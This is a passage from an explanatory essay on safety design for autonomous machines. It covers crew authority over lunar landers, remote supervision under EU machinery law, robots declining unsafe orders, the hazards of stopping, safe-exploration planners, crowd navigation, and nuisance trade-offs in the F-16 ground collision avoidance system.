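SpaceX is building a version of its Starship spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon. In a March 2026 audit, NASA's Office of Inspector General found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the lander met the manual-control requirement. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's tracking of the problem showed a "worsening trend". Blue Origin, which is building the other lander, had not yet made its main decisions on manual control.

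The auditors worried that if the two sides did not agree before the critical design review, when engineers largely settle the design, automation might become the only way to land, short of major changes late in the project. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. New Space Economy reports that the review had moved to August 2026. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, published after the audit, still describes the two sides as disagreeing. NASA is nevertheless speeding up work on the landers for missions in 2028, according to Beckinger's *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (2026).

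NASA has granted a waiver before, for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, which carries astronauts to the space station, but by then the company had flown the cargo version for years. The lunar lander will have no comparable record. To show with 95% confidence that an automatic landing fails less than once in 40 attempts, SpaceX would need about 120 successful landings in a row. NASA plans only a few uncrewed test flights before the lander carries astronauts.

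Apollo's history supports giving the crew control. Its commanders took over from the automatic guidance on all six landings, and on the first, Neil Armstrong flew past a boulder field that the computer was heading towards. However, Apollo's computer could not detect boulders, while a modern lander can scan the ground. Starship is also 171 feet tall, more than seven times the height of the Apollo lander, and it will land near the lunar south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees. NASA requires landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees. The Apollo landings do not show that a pilot could land such a tall vehicle safely by hand.

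Whether or not manual control would help, NASA would grant any waiver, not the crew. Astronauts could refuse to fly, but the design might be too far along to change by the time NASA assigned them to a mission. People who want to leave decisions with those at risk should therefore involve them while engineers are still designing the machine, whether it is a spacecraft or the maintenance worker's robot.

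### Supervisors at a distance

European law gives remote supervisors much less power than NASA gives astronauts. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Its exclusions include machinery designed for military use and, in nuclear installations, machinery whose compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

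Where such a machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must receive information from it remotely, including alerts about current or imminent dangerous situations. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are available only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through a device such as a camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

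A supervisor in the gas plant's control room could therefore stop the valve robot or send it back to the door, but the supervisory function would not let him order it to pass within 2 metres of the worker. The difference from NASA's rule makes sense if authority should go to the people in danger, because an astronaut is aboard the spacecraft and the supervisor is in another room. The restriction could still hurt somebody, because the supervisor might be unable to move the robot if its scanner failed while it was blocking the worker's only exit.

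*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) deals with robots at sea that nobody can supervise at times because they may be out of contact with their operators. It defines a mission as a series of goals. Each goal can end in success, failure or an exception, and the plan states what the robot does next in each case. Commanders can add constraints, such as requiring human permission before a particular step, and software checks the orders for contradictions before the robot leaves.

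This puts the request for consent at a point people have chosen beforehand. Under its plan, the valve robot might go to the doorway, ask the worker for permission, and then approach the valve. The plan also has to cover what happens if he does not answer. Silence may mean that he has not heard, or that the gas has overcome him. If the robot always treats silence as a refusal, it will leave the valve open when he most needs it closed. A better plan might have the robot ask a named colleague after ten seconds, with a default that depends on the gas reading.

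### When a robot should refuse an order

Human authority also needs limits when the person giving the order is mistaken or has no right to give it. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*, propose that a robot check five conditions before it accepts an instruction:

- It knows how to do the task.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- The person's role obliges the robot to comply.
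- The action does not violate any rule it has to follow.

They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot. When a person told it to walk forward off the edge of a surface, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it, and it then agreed. In another exchange, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle. The person told it to switch off its obstacle detection, and it refused again, this time because the person was not authorised to give that order.

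The two exchanges show different ways of answering a refusal. The promise to catch the robot made the order safe by adding a new fact, so the safety rule could stay in force. Switching off obstacle detection would have removed a protection, which required authority. If the maintenance worker can tell the robot that he has stepped into a recess, the robot may no longer need his permission to break the distance limit. But the robot has to be able to check such claims. The promise in the demonstration could have been false, and only the robot would have been damaged.

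When a robot refuses an order, it acts on the reasoning of designers who are not there, which is the problem human authority was supposed to solve. Under NASA's rule for crews, by contrast, the software does not have the final say on most decisions. A reasonable compromise depends on who is giving the order and who could be hurt. Astronauts have trained for years on their vehicle, and they share the risk if something goes wrong. A passer-by who tells a robot to ignore its obstacle detector may know nothing about the people behind the obstacle.

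### Other people's risk and consent under pressure

The worker's consent covers only the risk to himself. Suppose an override that lets the robot pass would reduce his chance of serious injury from 5% to 1%. It would also create a 1% chance that the robot hits a pipe, exposing six people next door, each of whom would then have a 10% chance of injury. Over a hundred such cases, overrides would on average prevent four serious injuries to workers and cause 0.6 injuries to others. Judged by total injuries, the override is justified, but the six people have not agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it. If there is no time to ask them, somebody else has to set a limit on their behalf. Leaving the decision with those at risk works best when everyone at risk can take part.

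Even an order to stop can harm another person. If the frightened worker sends the robot away while a colleague lies unconscious behind him, he decides for both of them. The designers could let the control room restart the mission, but then the worker could no longer be sure that the robot would stop when he told it to. They might have the robot always obey his order to stop when it is moving within his reach, but let it take another route to the valve if there is one.

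Having only bad options does not by itself invalidate consent, just as a patient with a burst appendix can validly agree to surgery. The worker's permission may therefore justify the robot's approach, though it is fair to ask how free his consent is when the alternative is toxic gas. His permission does not excuse the company if it neglected the valve or could have provided a shield, because he consented only to what should happen now that he is in danger.

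Employers can apply pressure without issuing a threat. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head, and one fell on him. His employers argued that he had known about the danger and carried on working. The House of Lords held that this did not mean he had agreed to bear the risk. In *ICI v Shatwell* (1965), two experienced shotfirers broke their employer's instructions and the law by testing detonators without taking shelter, and both were injured in an explosion. The Lords ruled that one of the men could not claim damages from the company for the other's part in the accident, because he had freely joined in.

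A waiver button on a robot could lead to either kind of case. If the robot always stops near people and managers complain about every delay, a worker who presses the button is in much the same position as the man under the crane. The log would record his consent but not the complaints that led to it. The company could reduce this pressure by protecting workers who refuse and having someone outside the production team review each waiver.

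Workers could also state their preferences during training, when there is no gas and no manager waiting. A worker might agree that the robot may pass him at half a metre if the gas approaches a deadly level, even if he cannot answer at the time. He would have time to ask questions and could withdraw his permission later. But he would not know where he will be standing or whether he will be hurt, and that knowledge was one of the main reasons for asking him on the spot.

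## Whether stopping is safe

Most of the protective devices described so far, from the pond robot's whiskers to the stop button, work by stopping the machine. Their designers assume that stopping puts the machine in a safe state. Whether it does depends on where the machine is and what it is doing.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot on a level floor, because a motionless robot cannot run anyone over and can wait for a technician. But a robot on a ramp needs brakes that hold without power, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. In a radioactive room, a robot's electronics absorb more radiation while it waits, and the damage may stop it from ever moving again.

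Several robots stopped for good at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. That October, a robot called Quince lost contact with its operators on the third floor of one reactor building after its communication cable failed. In 2015 another got stuck inside a reactor's containment vessel, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, cut its cable and abandoned it. TEPCO lost a third the same way in February 2017. A week earlier, its operators had pulled a cleaning robot out of the same vessel after about two hours, while it could still drive, because radiation was darkening the camera picture.

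A stranded robot endangers people mainly if somebody has to fetch it. Luckcuck and Farrell (2020), in *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describe workshops where nuclear operators, academics and the regulator ONR examined four robotic systems. The participants recognised that when a system fails, a person may have to go back into the hazard it was meant to keep people out of. A technician who spent 20 minutes freeing a robot where the dose rate is 30 millisieverts an hour would receive 10 millisieverts, at least five times the dose Anderson and Dennis estimated for a collision in their storage pond. A safety case that relies on the robot stopping should therefore include the dose from retrieving it.

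An aeroplane needs speed to stay in the air, so its only lasting safe state is on the ground. Even on the runway, stopping is safe only up to a decision speed called V1, which airline pilots work out before each take-off. Below V1 they can still brake within the remaining runway, but above it they continue the take-off even if an engine has failed. A twin-engined airliner must also stay within an hour's flight on one engine of a suitable airport, unless the regulator has approved a longer limit. The rule restricts the route while both engines are working because, after one fails, it is too late to choose a different ocean crossing.

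An underwater vehicle in trouble commonly drops a weight and floats to the surface, where it can radio its position. Under an ice shelf, floating up pins it against the ice, out of radio contact. The British research vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, and an inquiry could not be certain of the cause. A vehicle under ice has to turn back while it still has enough energy to reach open water.

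Most spacecraft have a safe mode, in which the software shuts down unnecessary equipment, points the solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This works well when the craft is coasting. But if the craft stops an engine burn meant to slow it into orbit around a planet, it can fly past the planet and the mission can be lost. Engineers therefore suspend the usual response during these burns. When the Cassini probe reached Saturn in 2004, its software was ready to switch to a backup engine and continue the 96-minute burn instead of stopping.

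The opposite happened to Japan's Akatsuki probe at Venus in 2010. It lost its stable orientation about two and a half minutes into a twelve-minute burn, and its software shut down the engine. The probe flew past Venus and waited five years for another attempt to enter orbit. A blocked valve had damaged the engine, so continuing might have failed too. The stakes are higher with a crew aboard. If the engine stops during a descent to the Moon, the astronauts begin to fall. The Apollo landers had a second engine that could take the crew back to orbit.

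The valve robot could endanger the maintenance worker without moving. Suppose his only way out is a corridor 1.2 metres wide, and the robot, which is 70 centimetres wide, halts in it because a sensor has failed. He has 50 centimetres to squeeze through, perhaps with an air cylinder on his back. When he comes within 2 metres, the monitor detects a person inside the distance limit and keeps the brakes on, as it was designed to do, so the robot stays in his way.

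### Acting only while a way out remains

To keep a safe state within reach, the planner may take an action only if a verified backup manoeuvre will still exist after it. A backup manoeuvre is a sequence of actions that would take the machine from its current state to a safe one without breaking a safety constraint.

For the valve robot on an open floor, the backup is to brake. Suppose it approaches a blind corner and can see only 0.6 metres of clear floor ahead. With the reaction time and deceleration assumed earlier, its speed *v* has to satisfy

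*0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 0.6*

which allows at most 0.7 metres per second. If it travelled at its usual 1 metre per second and a barrel stood just beyond its view, it would hit the barrel at about 0.9 metres per second, unless it could steer round it. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that every available action leads to a collision although none has happened yet. A monitor that waits until the barrel comes into view is too late.

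A planner that always keeps a backup can have a property called recursive feasibility: if it has a permitted plan now, it will have one at the next step too. Let the current plan be a step forward, *u₀*, followed by the braking actions *u₁* to *u_N*, which bring the robot to rest. After the robot takes the step forward, the planner looks for a better plan. If it finds none, it can still use

*u₁, u₂, …, u_N, stay still*

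and the same argument applies at every later step. The planner never has to search for an escape in an emergency, because it found one before it moved.

This reasoning depends on the brakes working as modelled and on the safe state remaining safe. In the gas plant, a spot that is safe now may be full of gas in five minutes. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) addresses hazards that change in this way. The safe area can shrink until the robot has no viable action. Their planner is designed to keep as many safe states as possible in the worst case, but they tested it only in simulation.

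Moving people also limit what a backup can guarantee. No robot can ensure that nobody walks into it, so designers often settle for having it at rest before any contact. That is reasonable on an open floor, but in the corridor the robot needs a backup that ends out of the worker's way, such as in a recess in the wall. It should enter the corridor only if it could get out of the way before the worker needed to pass. Its wheels could also turn freely when the power fails so that the worker could push it aside, although this would let it roll away on a ramp.

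Keeping a way to abort can restrict the mission. The first Apollo flights to the Moon followed a path that would swing the spacecraft back to Earth without another major engine burn. Apollo 13 left that path to reach its planned landing site, and an oxygen tank exploded about a day later. The crew got back onto a return path only because the lander's engine still worked.

### Exploring with a safe way back

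A robot exploring an unknown hazard has a harder problem, because it may learn that a place is dangerous only by going there. It may also be unable to leave, although much of the theory of exploration assumes that a robot can eventually leave any state it enters. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains why a robot cannot rely on that assumption. The SafeMDP method, introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), lets a robot visit a new place only if it has a safe way there and a safe way back. In a simulation without the return check, a rover soon had no safe path onward.

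Stephens, Budd and colleagues (2024), in *Planning under uncertainty for safe robot exploration using Gaussian process prediction*, extended this into SafeEstMDP, developed mainly at the University of Oxford. For a robot looking for radiation, it works as follows:

1. The robot measures the radiation where it stands. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for predicting values between measurements, estimates the level at each unvisited point and the uncertainty of the estimate.
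2. The planner uses these estimates to calculate the chance that each point is below the radiation limit, and adds them to a map of possible moves.
3. For each place worth visiting, it calculates the chance of getting there safely and the chance of then returning safely to somewhere the robot has already been. It rejects the place if either figure is below 99%.
4. It chooses among the remaining places by how much the robot would learn, how far it would travel and how safe the trip is.
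5. On the way, it repeats the safety check at each point and picks a new destination if the chance of arriving safely has fallen too low. When no acceptable place is left, exploration ends.

Stephens and colleagues compared SafeEstMDP with SafeMDP in simulations of a reactor room and part of a mine. Both methods mapped about the same share of the safe area, but SafeEstMDP needed far less travel, roughly a fifth as much in one layout, because it planned several moves ahead.

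The robot's safety and its ability to explore both depended heavily on the assumed distance over which radiation levels resemble each other. When the team set this distance to 2 metres, the robot broke the radiation limit in 0.5% of runs. At 2.5 metres, it explored more reliably but broke the limit in 3.25% of runs. At 1.5 metres, it could almost never explore more than 20% of the safe area.

Accounting for uncertainty still helped. In another set of simulations, a version that used only the best estimate of the radiation often ended up somewhere unsafe. A robot that turned back whenever a reading exceeded 30% of the limit was nearly always safe but often covered less ground, while one that turned back at 80% exceeded the limit far more often.

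The 99% requirement applies to each choice of destination, so a robot that accepted a 1% risk for each of 20 destinations would have an 18% chance of at least one failure. Most choices in the tests were much safer than that. The method requires only a high predicted chance of returning to some visited place, although Oxford Robotics Institute's *Exploring hazardous environments with mobile robots* describes the task as including a guarantee that the robot can always return safely to its start.

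The team also sent a four-legged Spot robot into the real mine, at Corsham in Wiltshire. They simulated the radiation because real sources would have endangered people. In three runs, the robot explored between 322 and 348 of about 400 accessible square metres and never broke the limit. In one run, it became more cautious as the readings rose and stopped exploring when it found nowhere ahead safe enough to visit. These results are encouraging evidence that the planner works on a real robot, but the simulated radiation could not damage the electronics, and the calculated chance of return did not include a snagged cable, the kind of failure that stranded Quince.

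Stephens and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle in open sea near the Faroe Islands, Guernsey and Norway. When the vehicle surfaced, the current could carry it into shallow water before it could dive again, so stopping was sometimes dangerous. With a required chance of 95%, the vehicle avoided every unsafe area in 30 runs, none of them under ice. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%, and at least 83% of each sea region was safe whatever the current did.

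### When the backup itself causes the injury

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A camera had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track her.

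Pulling over is usually a sensible backup, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the car had already stopped, which was safer, but it moved again because it had misclassified the crash. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

The machine therefore needs to check the conditions before it starts a backup manoeuvre, including whether anyone is touching it or lying beneath it. If it cannot detect this, its designers have to choose a default. On a city street, staying put seems better, because other drivers can usually see a stopped car and brake, and a person under the wheels cannot get away. The choice is harder on a fast road in fog. The valve robot has a similar problem if it starts backing out of the corridor while the worker lies unconscious behind it.

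### Crowds and the freezing robot

A cautious planner can also stop when nothing is wrong. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot's surroundings become so complex that the planner treats every path forward as unsafe and the robot stays where it is.

Suppose the planner models each person's possible positions as a circle whose radius grows by half a metre every second. After three seconds, each circle covers about 7 square metres. In a crowd with one person per square metre, the overlapping circles cover nearly the whole floor and leave no clear path.

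*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path, unless its planner also modelled cooperation. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a gap may open only after somebody starts to walk towards it, so a planner that treats their paths as fixed will miss that gap.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot that had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. They gave it a roughly human shape and a sun hat because people had hardly noticed an earlier version. Their cooperative planner predicted the robot's path and the nearby people's paths together, giving little weight to combinations in which anyone came too close. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards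 avoiding the other, the operator stopped it and the team counted the run as unsafe.

Over 488 runs, including some steered by people, the results were:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts cooperation and likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner without cooperation often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. A fourth planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe by this measure, but it stopped completely when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, the cooperative planners also failed consistently. An operator stayed within a few metres throughout and probably affected how people behaved, though this applied to every planner.

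Newer planners freeze less often in simulation. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports that a robot that follows the flow of the crowd froze less often than robots using the other methods it compares. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a planner that reached its goal in more than 99% of runs through very dense crowds. It did so without a collision in only 86% of runs, so in about 13% it reached its goal but hit someone on the way.

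People may still prefer a robot that stops. *Look Further* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour. Trautman and colleagues add that a completely stopped robot can confuse people, because they cannot tell whether it is waiting for them or switched off. This causes only a delay in a cafeteria, but a robot frozen in a doorway during an evacuation could hold up everyone behind it.

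Cooperative prediction has its own danger in hazardous places because it relies on people to move, and a worker who is trapped or dazed by gas will not step aside. The robot can use predicted cooperation to choose a promising route, but its braking distance should be short enough to protect someone who does not move.

### What the four views have to change

Defenders of fixed limits can add a rule that the robot must never enter a state without a verified backup. This prevents the robot from moving itself into an infeasible situation, though a spreading leak could still create one. The rule also complicates the safety monitor, which needs more than a distance reading and a brake because it has to determine where the robot can safely stop and whether the route there is clear. Engineers can keep the monitor simple on an open floor and restrict entry to places such as the corridor, where stopping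 could trap someone.

Anyone who weighs risks has to include the risk of stopping. Suppose that halting in the corridor has a 2% chance of trapping the worker in the gas, while driving on has a 0.5% chance of injuring him. A planner that counted only collisions would stop and expose him to four times the risk. Comparing the two risks avoids that mistake, but the tests of SafeEstMDP suggest that a small modelling error could easily change the answer.

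A ranking has to apply to whole plans, including how they end. Dennis and colleagues ranked only the next action. In the gas plant, the ranking should also put keeping the worker's escape route clear above staying 2 metres away from him, so that the robot may pass him at 1 metre if that lets him escape.

If the decision is left to the people at risk, a single stop button may not be enough. The worker in the corridor may press it because he is afraid of being hit, when he needs the robot to leave. A second button marked "move away" would let him choose, much as NASA requires crews to be able to tell an approaching spacecraft to hold or break away. Such commands can't reach some machines, such as a vehicle under ice or a distant probe in the middle of a burn, so people have to decide before the machine sets out whether it should stop, continue or turn back when something fails.

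## Whether interference leads people to switch protection off

A backup manoeuvre is useless if somebody has disabled the system that performs it. The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked their requirements with this danger in mind. The US Air Force has flown the system on F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots can turn it off, so its record gives some idea of whether people will accept a machine that takes control from them.

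### Crashes that warnings did not prevent

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, focused on a target or unconscious. Hard turns drain blood from the brain and can make a pilot black out. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites research that such a blackout incapacitates the pilot for about 28 seconds. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, ground collisions account for roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths.

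Older systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who had blacked out. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings, or turned the systems off entirely, because there were so many false alarms. They considered this the main limitation of the technology at the time.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority:

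1. **Do no harm.** The system may move the aircraft only if it is reasonably certain that this will not make the situation worse.
2. **Do not impede the pilot.** It must not get in the way of the mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Collision avoidance, the purpose of the system, ranks last among its priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source software of this kind, explains that pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, leaving them unprotected. Needless pull-ups could also distract or disorient a pilot.

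Safety systems can also kill people directly. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led automatic software to push their noses down repeatedly. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, concludes from these crashes that showing that a system prevents collisions is not enough. It proposes judging the system by a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. The risk with the system includes collisions it was never designed to prevent, those it fails to prevent, and those it causes. A ratio below 1 means that the system makes flying safer.

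A simple extension shows why interference matters. Let *r* be the risk ratio when the system is on, and *s* the share of flying that pilots do with it off. If both kinds of flying are otherwise equally dangerous, the overall ratio is

*R = s + (1 − s)r*

Here are two invented systems, one that intervenes readily and one that holds back:

| | Intervenes readily | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio when on | 0.05 | 0.15 |
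| Share of flying with it off | 40% | 5% |
| Crashes remaining out of every 100 | 43 | 19 |

The second system allows three times as many crashes when it is on, but fewer than half as many pilots die overall. This result depends on the shares in the third row, which designers can only guess before pilots start using the system.

The three requirements cannot be ranked so that each takes absolute priority over the next, because a system that never acted would satisfy the first two perfectly. The ranking works only because the designers set a threshold for each requirement. They must decide how certain "reasonably certain" is, and how early an intervention has to be before it impedes the pilot.

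### From predicted path to pull-up

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the autopilot began a recovery now. Skoog describes the predicted recovery as a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then a climb. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

The software then looks up the ground below this path in a digital terrain map, including a strip on either side because the aircraft's position and the prediction may be slightly wrong. It divides this area into sections by distance and keeps the highest point in each, which produces a simple profile of the ground ahead. In the version described in FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, the software then adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet to cover computing time and errors in position, prediction and mapping. If the predicted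 recovery would dip into the buffer, the aircraft has to pull up.

Before the autopilot takes over, the software checks for faults. It stays inactive if it cannot verify the sensor readings that show which way up the aircraft is, because pulling "up" while upside down would send the aircraft into the ground. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is descending to land. Otherwise, the autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

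The manoeuvre is violent for a good reason. Ignoring the roll, an aircraft in a shallow descent at a vertical speed of *w* that pulls up at *n* times gravity loses a height of about

*h = w² / 2(n − 1)g*

before it levels off. At 50 metres per second, a 5-g pull-up takes about 32 metres and a 2-g pull-up about 127. A gentle system therefore has to act sooner, while an alert pilot may still intend to pull up himself.

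The pilot has several ways to stay in charge. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches, so the pilot can pull up first. A disoriented pilot can also request a recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, an early test team let pilots override the system at all times because they insisted on final authority, but extensive testing and talks with F-22 test pilots changed that attitude. Defence Blog reports that the version in service still has an override.

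### How many seconds early is too early

Lyons and colleagues explain how the Air Force measured what pilots would accept. Pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery that started before this threshold would annoy them. The nuisance budget is the time between the threshold and the last moment when a recovery at the aircraft's maximum performance could still avoid the ground.

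Lyons and colleagues measured the budget in seconds, while earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Suppose a system always acts when the aircraft has 200 metres more height than it needs to recover. In a steep dive, descending at 100 metres per second, it acts 2 seconds before the last possible moment. In a gentle descent at 10 metres per second, it acts 20 seconds before, when the pilot still has plenty of time and probably already plans to pull up. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation approximated the acceptable time for all aircraft, once it allowed for how sharply each one could pull up. They do not give the number of seconds.

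All the system's errors have to fit within this time margin. If the margin were 2 seconds, an aircraft descending at 100 metres per second would have 200 metres to cover errors in its position, terrain map and autopilot. If those errors added up to 250 metres, no setting could avoid both nuisance to pilots and the risk of acting too late. Under the ranking, engineers should accept some late recoveries, so a better map can save lives without changing how much interference pilots have to tolerate.

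Testing the finished system required flying a real aircraft toward mountains. Skoog planned to simulate every run first and to begin with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, which is how long the crew could wait before it was too late to recover. For certain runs that imitated past accidents, the crew then reduced this to 3 seconds, 2 seconds and finally 1.5, but never less. They stopped earlier if they reached their comfort threshold, and staff in a control room monitored the aircraft's height, dive angle and speed and could call off the run.

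The 1.5-second floor was a safety limit for the tests, separate from the nuisance budget. LeClair and colleagues report that Air Force testers regard margins above 8 seconds as routine, those below 4 as medium risk and those below 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the testers require an automatic recovery system already well tested and trusted. "High risk" here means an assumed crash probability of about 1 in 1,000, a figure nobody has validated statistically.

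### What happened in service

Auto GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents of this kind in the historical record. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 pilots and 10 F-16s since 2014. The laboratory's page was written before the summer of 2022 and dates the latest confirmed save to July 2020. The guide from the FAA VAIL Project says that equipped F-16s had gone more than eight years without a crash of this kind.

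One of those pilots was a trainee from an allied country who blacked out during a practice fight in 2016. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes him telling NASA engineers that he thought he was waking up in bed while his instructor screamed "recover, recover" in his helmet. A warning would not have helped him, since he had not heard his instructor either.

These saves show that the system worked in aircraft whose pilots had left it on. It is harder to establish whether they left it on because it rarely interfered. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms contributed most to their trust in it. The pilots also valued its reliability, the arrows on the display and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled their training.

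That supports the designers' reasoning, but test pilots had seen the system developed and may be more patient with it than pilots in an ordinary squadron. Skoog, who managed the project, also co-wrote the study. Nobody tested the reasoning directly by giving half the squadrons a version that interfered more often and counting how many pilots switched it off. The nearest comparison is with the older warning systems, which pilots did switch off, but those systems differed in other ways too.

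### The same idea in a light aircraft

Small private aircraft also need this protection, but a version that NASA developed for them interfered far more often in one study. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) ran recordings of 8,241 flight segments by Cessna 172s, a common four-seat aircraft, through the software to see when it would have taken control. It would have done so needlessly at least once in 34% of the segments. In total, it would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour.

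Most of these activations happened near airports, especially when pilots were practising landing and taking off again without stopping. The software already blocked activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In one month's data, this raised the share of flights without any activation from 40% to 66%, but aircraft still triggered activations just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues warn that an automatic manoeuvre there could put the aircraft in danger. Such an activation would break the first requirement as well as the second.

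The system prevented a collision in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, about the rate that Auto GCAS, the fighter version, was designed to achieve. Despite this level of protection, a flying school would probably soon switch the system off.

The 34% figure is uncertain because the software never flew on those aircraft. The recordings came from position broadcasts, so Hook and colleagues had to estimate details such as bank angle and could not allow for wind. Some activations came from faulty position data, and a few were justified because the pilots were practising emergency landings.

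Flight tests gave a more favourable result. LeClair and colleagues fitted NASA's software to a light aircraft, flew it for 61.3 hours over 53 flights, including low flying and operations around airports, and reported little nuisance. At the rate seen in the recordings, the software would have activated about 120 times. The results may differ because of the software version, better sensor data or the way test pilots fly. A larger trial with student pilots would help to explain the difference, since training flights produced the most activations in the recordings.

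LeClair and colleagues propose limiting nuisance activations to one in 1,000 hours for aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, and one in 10 hours for flights that stay at the lowest recommended clearance over mountains. Two activations an hour is twenty times the looser limit, although they did not write that limit for practice landings.

A light aircraft's autopilot generally pulls up at less than 2 g, so it has to start sooner than a fighter's. But a light aircraft can turn sharply because it flies slowly, so NASA's software checks a climbing turn to the left or right as well as a straight climb. The software takes over only when just one of the three would still clear the ground, and it flies that one. A pilot heading towards a ridge can therefore carry on for longer before the software steps in, if there is room to turn away.

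### Fences that workers climb over

Factory workers have a different reason to bypass protection. An interlock stops a robot when someone opens a door in its fence, whether or not that person is in danger. Workers expect the stop, but it holds up production, and someone who only wants to free a jammed part may see it as a nuisance. More accurate sensing would not help, because the interlock is working as designed.

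Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan, died in 1981 while checking a faulty robot. According to IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, he reportedly jumped over a chain fence and switched the robot on by accident. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes his death without mentioning a fence, so it is unclear whether he crossed one and, if he did, why.

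Writers often mention Urada together with Robert Williams, whom a robot killed at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Williams's death is poor evidence about bypassed safeguards, because his employer had sent him into the machine's path and he did not have to bypass a guard to get there. An automated storage system was malfunctioning, and somebody asked him to climb into the racks to keep parts moving. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind.

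Both men were dealing with a breakdown when they died. Designers tend to plan protection around normal operation, when nobody needs to be inside the fence, but workers are most tempted to bypass it when something has gone wrong. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for guard interlocks, designers should therefore consider why workers might want to defeat a guard and reduce their reasons to do so. For example, a slow mode that lets a technician watch the fault up close gives him less reason to climb the fence, which raising the fence would not do.

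At the gas plant, the valve robot's monitor could cause both kinds of irritation. The engineers can improve its sensors if it stops the robot for coats on hooks. But if it correctly stops the robot whenever a technician comes near to clean the camera, they should give him a safe way to do that job, or he may start unplugging the monitor.

### Whether protection makes people bolder

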